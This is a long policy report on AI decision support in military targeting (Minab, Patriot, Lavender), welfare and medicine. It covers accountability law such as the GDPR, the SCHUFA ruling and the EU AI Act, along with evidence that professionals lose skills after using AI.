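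A normal damage assessment might have supplied some of the missing evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out an in-depth third phase of such assessments, but did not do so for Minab. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American official said the inquiry was meant to replace this phase, while another source said both could have gone ahead at once.

#### What went wrong

Most accounts attribute the strike to records that people failed to update, and no public finding shows that a model's hidden reasoning caused it. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list. Völkerrechtsblog, a forum on international law, cites an internal American report that also attributed the strike to human error rather than technology.

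However, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This does not show that a model misjudged anything, because software that only passed on the database entry would have made the same recommendation. Headlines saying that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike therefore claim more than this evidence supports.

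A model with fully visible reasoning would probably not have saved the school. Once a database lists a building as a naval facility, every later step can be visible and logically sound even though the target is wrong. The reviewers most needed to know how old the evidence was. A map that combines many sources can make its age harder to notice, and checking the site against the same database would only have confirmed the mistake.

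Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This misunderstanding about who checks the data makes automation bias more likely, especially when reviewers have only minutes for each target. Völkerrechtsblog questions whether human error can be separated from AI, because these systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

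The necessary check was fairly easy. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. If it takes 30 minutes to search for a site online and compare it with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. That would be hard to manage on the eve of a war, but the entry had been wrong for about ten years. Speed on the day therefore cannot fully explain the error, though it reduced the last chance to catch it.

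Speed also affects how many mistakes a force makes before it discovers the first. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, though it did not necessarily create it. If 1% of a target list is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make about one mistake on the first day and can look for others before it continues, while a force that strikes 1,000 will make about ten.

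Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and staff use more public information about civilian activity. Checking public sources should catch some errors like the one at Minab, because an online map does not depend on the military's database. An enemy could also exploit these sources by listing a missile store as a school. Maven still cannot correct the database itself, and reviewers may place too much trust in targets it has not flagged.

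### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Brief human review caused deaths long before current AI. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles twice shot down friendly aircraft. Patriot used rules that programmers had written, and its operators could let it engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The British military inquiry found that Patriot's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked communication links that could have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had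 emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system over spotting false alarms. On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later drew attention in a review to how few real missiles there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie passed one battery, and Patriot misclassified one aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew who knew only that Patriot classified 99.99% of aircraft correctly might believe every alarm.

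Engineers could read Patriot's rules, which makes the system much less opaque than a neural network. But the crew could not examine those rules in a minute, so for that decision they were in much the same position as someone using an opaque system. Independent evidence could have helped them, such as a radio call to someone who knew which aircraft were returning.

### Israel's Lavender system

Press reports about Lavender describe similarly short reviews of people rather than aircraft. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on features they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as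 37,000 people.

The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people and judged the system right about 90% of the time, and that the army then allowed its widespread use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

If the 90% accuracy figure applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Confirming that a target is male would catch a mistake only if the person was a woman. It would miss a man listed because he shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone, so the review would catch few errors. It would also take the army little time, since one person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve the entire list in about 206 hours.

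The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and settling the dispute would require records of what analysts checked and how long they took. Even if the military's description is accurate, the kind of error seen at Minab could still happen if analysts confirmed a target using the same sources that had put the person in the database.

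### Whether speed improves judgment

Supporters argue that systems such as Maven improve human judgment by taking over clerical work such as gathering data, which gives analysts more time to think about what the data means. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

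Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar case for other military work. Planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours, and they expect AI to shorten this while keeping the quality of decisions and the role of human judgment. They also note that large staffs and careful procedures have not prevented disasters such as the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In their case studies, the main obstacle to using AI is access to data that units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides. Minab is evidence for their concern about data, because the American military already had the information that could have saved the school.

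The argument that Maven frees analysts' time depends on how commanders use the time saved. If Cukor's 3% applied to the 2003 cell of 2,000 people, their analysis would equal the work of 60 full-time analysts, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A cell of 20 using Maven has at most 14.4 minutes for each, even if the software does all the gathering. A cell of 60 could keep the 43 minutes with 97% fewer people than in 2003. Cukor was speaking generally, not about that cell, but the calculation shows how analysts could spend all their time on analysis and still give each target less thought.

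Critics argue that at this speed, people give formal approval but no longer decide in any useful sense. Defense One sees the Minab strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Albergotti that staff risk relying too much on the machine's output and cutting short critical review. But he also told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

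Formal approval is hard to distinguish from real review by looking at the decisions alone. A commander who approves all of 1,000 recommendations may have received 1,000 good ones or may have had no time to find the bad ones, and the records would show the same 1,000 human approvals.

There is little evidence about the results of strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) questions Maven's benefits, drawing on early American experiments in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after the technology arrived. The increase does not prove that Maven was responsible, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. The exercise with 20 people does not settle the matter either, because its best-known result concerns how much work the cell could do, not how often it chose the wrong target.

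The case for speed is much stronger for a missile launcher that may fire or drive away than for a building. An attacker who delays a strike on a building may still lose surprise or give the enemy time to move what is inside, but a command can do most of the checking before a war begins. It could also block strikes on any fixed target whose record is older than a set limit until someone has looked at a recent image. By contrast, officials could ignore the warnings before Minab and continue.

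Armed forces could run an exercise to measure how speed affects reviewers' ability to catch wrong targets. Organisers could hide 50 schools, labelled as barracks, in a list of genuine targets, and count how many the reviewers reject at 100 targets a day and at 1,000. If reviewers caught 45 at the slower pace and only 10 at the faster one, commanders would know that the extra speed had led reviewers to miss 35 more schools.

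## Who must give reasons and who is held responsible

When a decision harms someone, a court or an inquiry usually asks what the decision-maker knew and whether it was enough to justify the decision. A welfare official needs facts that satisfy the rule she applied. A doctor needs grounds that competent colleagues would accept, and a commander needs sufficient evidence that a building was a lawful target. An AI system's recommendation may not meet any of these standards on its own. If the system has a good track record, its recommendation can count as evidence, but the decision-maker still has to show that she knew the record and had reason to think it applied to the case.

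### Blame without control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a machine's failure tends to fall on the nearest person. She called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator who had little control over what went wrong absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

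In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, so a person in a moral crumple zone need not be innocent. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person to watch the road.

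Philosophers have worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the user can fully predict a machine that learns from experience, so its mistakes may leave a "responsibility gap". Such a gap can help to create a moral crumple zone, because institutions dislike leaving a death unexplained and may blame whoever was closest if they can't find anyone who deserves it.

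Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in a 2016 paper on autonomous weapons that it matters more whether a technology distributes risk fairly, and that the public is responsible for regulating its design and manufacture. Their argument moves responsibility from the single error to the earlier decision to accept a certain error rate. A hospital cannot predict which cancers its software will miss, but it can measure how many the software misses and decide whether that is acceptable, and it is at fault if it never measures.

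The reply works less well for military plans and other advice whose error rate nobody can measure. It also leaves some victims with nobody to blame, because even a properly tested system will sometimes be wrong. Those victims may still deserve compensation, which does not have to depend on blame.

### The duty to give reasons

Under British law, relying on an opaque recommendation can make a government decision unlawful. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explained in 2025 that benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. A department that cannot explain its decision may face a legal challenge for that reason alone. It may also act unlawfully if its officials apply a fixed result without considering the individual case, or hand over a power that Parliament gave them. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but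 presumes that a person is responsible for the computers.

These rules are easier to apply to a refusal than to the choice of whom to investigate. Since about 2022 the British welfare department has used a model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and staff review those that score above a threshold. The department's own analyses found significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and whether people lived as a couple. A claimant who receives only the reasons for a refusal could not see these differences.

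### Scores that amount to decisions

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, legislation authorises or the person explicitly consents to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

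An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

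The court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The German court that referred the case had warned that if the score did not count as a decision, nobody might owe the woman an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain because only the lender would have made a decision, and the lender could not explain because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

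After this ruling, it matters how much the score determines the outcome, even when a person signs the decision. A system like the one in Polish job centres, where staff rarely changed the result, would be hard to present as mere advice. Fraud scores are a less clear case, because officials may approve many of the claims that the software selects for investigation, but the investigation itself can do serious harm.

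### What an explanation has to contain

The same court considered what an explanation must contain after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

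According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see. Under the judgment itself, complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

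Even when nobody can follow the model's calculations, an organisation can meet part of this duty by rerunning a claim with one fact changed and checking whether the score changes. Unlike a written explanation, a rerun directly shows how the change affects the score. If the Dutch tax administration had rerun childcare benefit applications with only the applicant's nationality changed, it would have seen how nationality affected the scores.

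Changing one fact at a time can miss discrimination that comes from several facts together. Suppose an applicant's postcode and birthplace both indicate her ethnic origin. Changing only the postcode might hardly affect her score, because the model could still use her birthplace. An agency would have to test combinations as well, and compare results across groups of applicants.

### The EU's AI Act

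The AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that helps decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Green's argument that people are poor at this kind of supervision applies to this requirement too.

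These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027. High-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules start may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

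Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It covers decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, as the affected person believes, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR rule, this right also applies to decisions that are only partly automated.

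The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a claimant can rely on Article 86 before then.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside the GDPR rule because a doctor formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Article 86 only partly solves this problem, because it covers the uses listed in the Act but apparently not software that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

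### Two American cases about secret formulas

American challenges to secret scores have relied on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case about the COMPAS reoffending score, the defendant objected that he could not check how the developer's secret formula had weighed his information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the information itself and that the score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges that the formula was secret and that studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

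Teachers had more success in *Houston Federation of Teachers* in 2017. Their school district used a private company's secret formula to rate them from their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers could not recalculate their ratings to check for errors. A federal judge allowed their due process claim to proceed, reasoning that a district could stop using a secret formula without making the company reveal it. In a settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of ratings they could not verify.

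The scoring formulas in *Loomis* and the Houston teachers' case were both secret, but the judge in *Loomis* had other grounds for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job because of her score. American law and the SCHUFA judgment take a fairly similar approach, in which a person's right to check a score grows stronger as the score comes closer to deciding the case.

### When a doctor is negligent

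A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must usually show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances, and that this caused an injury. English courts generally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, as long as it has a logical basis. A doctor who followed opaque software would have a stronger defence if she could point to good test results on similar patients than if she knew only that the hospital had bought the software. As more doctors use such software, courts may also come to see ignoring it as negligent.

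American malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals sometimes share the liability, but software companies usually face little of it. This can put doctors in a "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for the failures of software they rarely build, choose or test themselves.

AJMC also describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. Bernstein suggests that people may think AI is more accurate than it is. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient. This makes sense, because a doctor who dismisses a warning is usually right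 if nine in ten of the system's warnings are false.

A radiologist's legally safest course is to accept an AI's warnings, even when she thinks they are wrong. She will seldom face a jury for rejecting an incorrect warning, because the patient comes to no harm. But if she dismisses a warning and the patient has cancer, the patient's lawyer can show that the AI found it. If she accepts a false warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy but usually has little to sue over.

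This pressure could help patients if the software is more accurate than the radiologist, because her overrides might do harm. But the hospital could no longer treat her agreement as a second opinion, and more healthy patients would have needless tests. The pressure is weaker when the software finds nothing, because a doctor who still suspects cancer can protect herself by ordering another test. Fear of liability may therefore lead to more testing rather than to agreement with the software in every case.

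Jurors' view of a doctor may depend on when the doctor consults the AI. In a later experiment that AJMC describes, jurors judged a radiologist more favourably if the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it. Reading in this order also leaves a record of the doctor's own opinion, which a hospital needs to learn whether overriding the AI helps. Neither experiment reproduced a real trial, in which jurors hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict together.

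#### Telling doctors who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published by Liu and Wu in July 2026, reports an experiment on whether assigning responsibility changes what doctors do. Liu and Wu analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, stated how confident they were, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their first answer.

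The first group read no statement about responsibility. The second read that the physician was fully responsible, and the third that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw a reminder about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| What physicians read about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
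|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Physician and developers are equally responsible | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The group with the reminder was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the group that read nothing (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The lower accuracy under equal responsibility was not statistically significant, but the wider gap between confidence and accuracy was.

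The groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the advice. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups then revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than those in the other two groups. Since the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group, its physicians apparently chose better when to revise. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The reminder may also have worked simply by prompting physicians to look at the case again. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit without changing who is liable.

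Full responsibility brought no detectable improvement, which counts against the idea that doctors will check AI more carefully if they alone bear the blame. But with only 24 doctors in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of nearly nine points to a gain of nearly ten. The doctors faced no real patients or lawsuits, and doctors who saw the reminder every day might start to ignore it.

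### What a commander has to verify

The AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The main rules for these systems come from the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including how long the target will stay in place.

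Courts judge a commander's decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander whose judgement later proves wrong may therefore still have acted lawfully.

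A reasonable commander does not have to follow every step of a system's reasoning, but it is hard to use a recommendation reasonably without knowing how the system performs on similar targets. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard.

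An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical strike in which an ally's AI system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander doesn't know the analysts who prepared the target and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, while the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes that the legal officer ask, among other things, where the data came from and whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. These questions are useful only if staff have prepared the answers beforehand, because nobody could research them in 30 seconds.

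The reasonable commander standard can miss mistakes caused by how an organisation shares information. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's correction never reached the commanders. A commander in that position might meet the standard, unless a feasible check would have revealed the school.

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers crimes by subordinates. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, commanders must act to prevent and punish violations of the law of war. A superior can be held responsible if he had information that should have alerted him to a subordinate's violation and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

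This doctrine does not fit software well, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The staff who believed its recommendation may not have committed one either, since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. This is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The gap narrows once errors become known, because a commander who keeps using a system after repeated reports that it misidentifies homes is no longer making an honest mistake. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

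#### What the Pentagon's weapons directive leaves out

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options. The directive applies to a missile that selects its own target, but not to a program that selects a target for a person to approve.

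They attribute this omission to the assumption that such programs leave human judgment intact. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision by the time a person sees the options. The law of war still applies to these strikes, but on this reading the directive sets no specific standard for how people should oversee software that proposes targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, conduct legal reviews of such software, and keep records of its outputs and written reasoning. These records would help an inquiry establish what a commander saw, although the written reasoning might not reflect how the software reached its outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want staff to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and a named individual to be accountable for each engagement.

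Naming one person as responsible could create a moral crumple zone if that person has no time to check the targets. An officer who approves several hundred targets in a shift would be accountable for decisions he could barely read. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by also holding accountable the senior officer who decides how many targets staff must process, and by letting reviewers refuse any target they have not had time to verify.

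### What decision-makers should be able to say afterwards

The answers below go beyond what the law in some countries now requires. An official, doctor or commander would need them to show that the decision was based on more than the system's recommendation.

| | Official who refuses a benefit | Doctor who makes a diagnosis | Commander who approves a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for the decision** | "These facts about your claim do not satisfy this rule." | "These findings made this the most reasonable diagnosis." | "This evidence showed a military objective, and we expected this much civilian harm." |
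| **Reason for relying on the system** | "It used these data lawfully, and this is how they affected your result." | "It performed well in tests on patients like this one." | "Tests had covered similar targets and conditions." |
| **Independent check** | "I examined your evidence and could have decided differently." | "This was my own view, and this is why I kept it or changed it." | "We compared the target with a recent source that the system had not used." |
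| **Who can demand the answer** | The claimant, a tribunal or a court | The patient, a court or the body that licenses doctors | A superior officer, an official inquiry or a court |

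## Loss of the skills that checking and fallback need

Many safeguards against a machine's errors depend on people who can do the task themselves. A radiologist must be able to read a scan to recognise a false alarm, and a welfare office can drop faulty software only if its staff can assess claims without it. When an organisation relies on a machine, experienced staff can get worse at the task, newcomers may never learn it, and the organisation may cut the posts of those who can do it.

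### How each loss happens

Experienced people lose a skill mainly by not using it. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which covered 189 results from 53 studies of skill decay. The meta-analysis found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. An organisation can detect this kind of loss fairly easily by comparing people's results with their own earlier ones. Using a machine can also make people less attentive when they work without it, and this effect could appear within weeks.

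Newcomers have no earlier results to compare with their current ones. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) warns that trainees who read fewer routine scans may not develop the same judgement, a problem known as "never-skilling". In a *Guardian* article summarised in IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran point out that trainee doctors used to struggle to list possible diagnoses and then learned from the ones they had missed, but a chatbot can now give them a nearly complete list. Bajaj and Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may be unable to learn it later. Hospital staff might not notice the gap for years, until the trainee has to work alone.

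An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff get worse at it. Suppose a benefits agency has 40 officials who can assess claims without software. It stops training new ones, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After ten years about 14 are left. They may all be as good as ever, in which case testing them would not reveal the loss. If the agency cuts the posts instead, it loses the skill at once, but may not notice until the software fails.

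### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible adenomas. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

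The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from about three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, and only four of the endoscopists improved. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

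This design cannot separate the software's effect from other changes that winter, because every centre had the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. The study could have tested this by recording how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, but it did not. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

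Other results also make the finding harder to interpret. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. The two centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a slightly lower rate than before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may have only partly made up for less careful searching.

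Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Reiss reports that Osmani also doubted that doctors could lose a skill within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they had such software. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less thoroughly without the software. Either problem would harm patients, but a lapse in attention may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

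### Evidence from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese centre that had detection software in half of its rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half with the software and half without, in matched groups of patients. They tracked the doctors' performance with a running total that compared detections with an expected rate. In unaided procedures, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas maintained a higher rate, and weaker ones showed no significant change.

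Three years is long enough to reveal a gradual loss of skill that the Polish study would have missed, but also long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some harm caused by the software. Since the endoscopists worked both with and without the software, the study cannot show how good they would have become without ever using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, called the result reassuring but noted that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software among its authors.

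Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, objected to the study on different grounds. Doctors had found more large adenomas and cancers without the software than with it, and Henry and East suggested that the software distracted them with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding dangerous growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team said that the numbers were small (31 cancers without the software and 16 with it). The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the team thought differences between the patients were a likelier explanation than missed cancers. This is plausible, but it also means that the matching had not made the two groups fully comparable.

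A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the software altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

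| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes that group's result less certain.

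Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without the software and fading once they stop using it. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to work without the software throughout, to show what would have happened anyway.

### Experiments on unaided work after AI help

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI help, but they have mostly tested short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some people had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Those people solved 57% of the last three, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74%.

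Much of that gap may have come from whom the researchers chose to analyse. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. In a second experiment the researchers screened people before giving them the AI, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the unaided group 77%. AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the unaided group.

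The people who used the AI had probably practised less than the unaided group or become less willing to make an effort. They are very unlikely to have forgotten fractions, because the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes.

AI help can also prevent people from learning something new. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it.

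However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. A study session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller benefit remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. People chose how to use the AI in this experiment and the one on fractions, so more motivated learners may simply have asked for explanations more often.

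These experiments suggest that trainees should get hints and explanations before answers. They are much weaker evidence about whether a radiologist with 20 years of experience will lose her skill.

### Public agencies and armed forces

No comparable before-and-after measurements seem to exist for caseworkers or targeting staff. The nearest office example in Lenharo's article is about accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

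*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a hypothetical target-identification task. The cadets were better than similar members of the public at judging when to rely on an algorithm. This is evidence about automation bias, but it does not show whether officers lose skills after years of using an algorithm.

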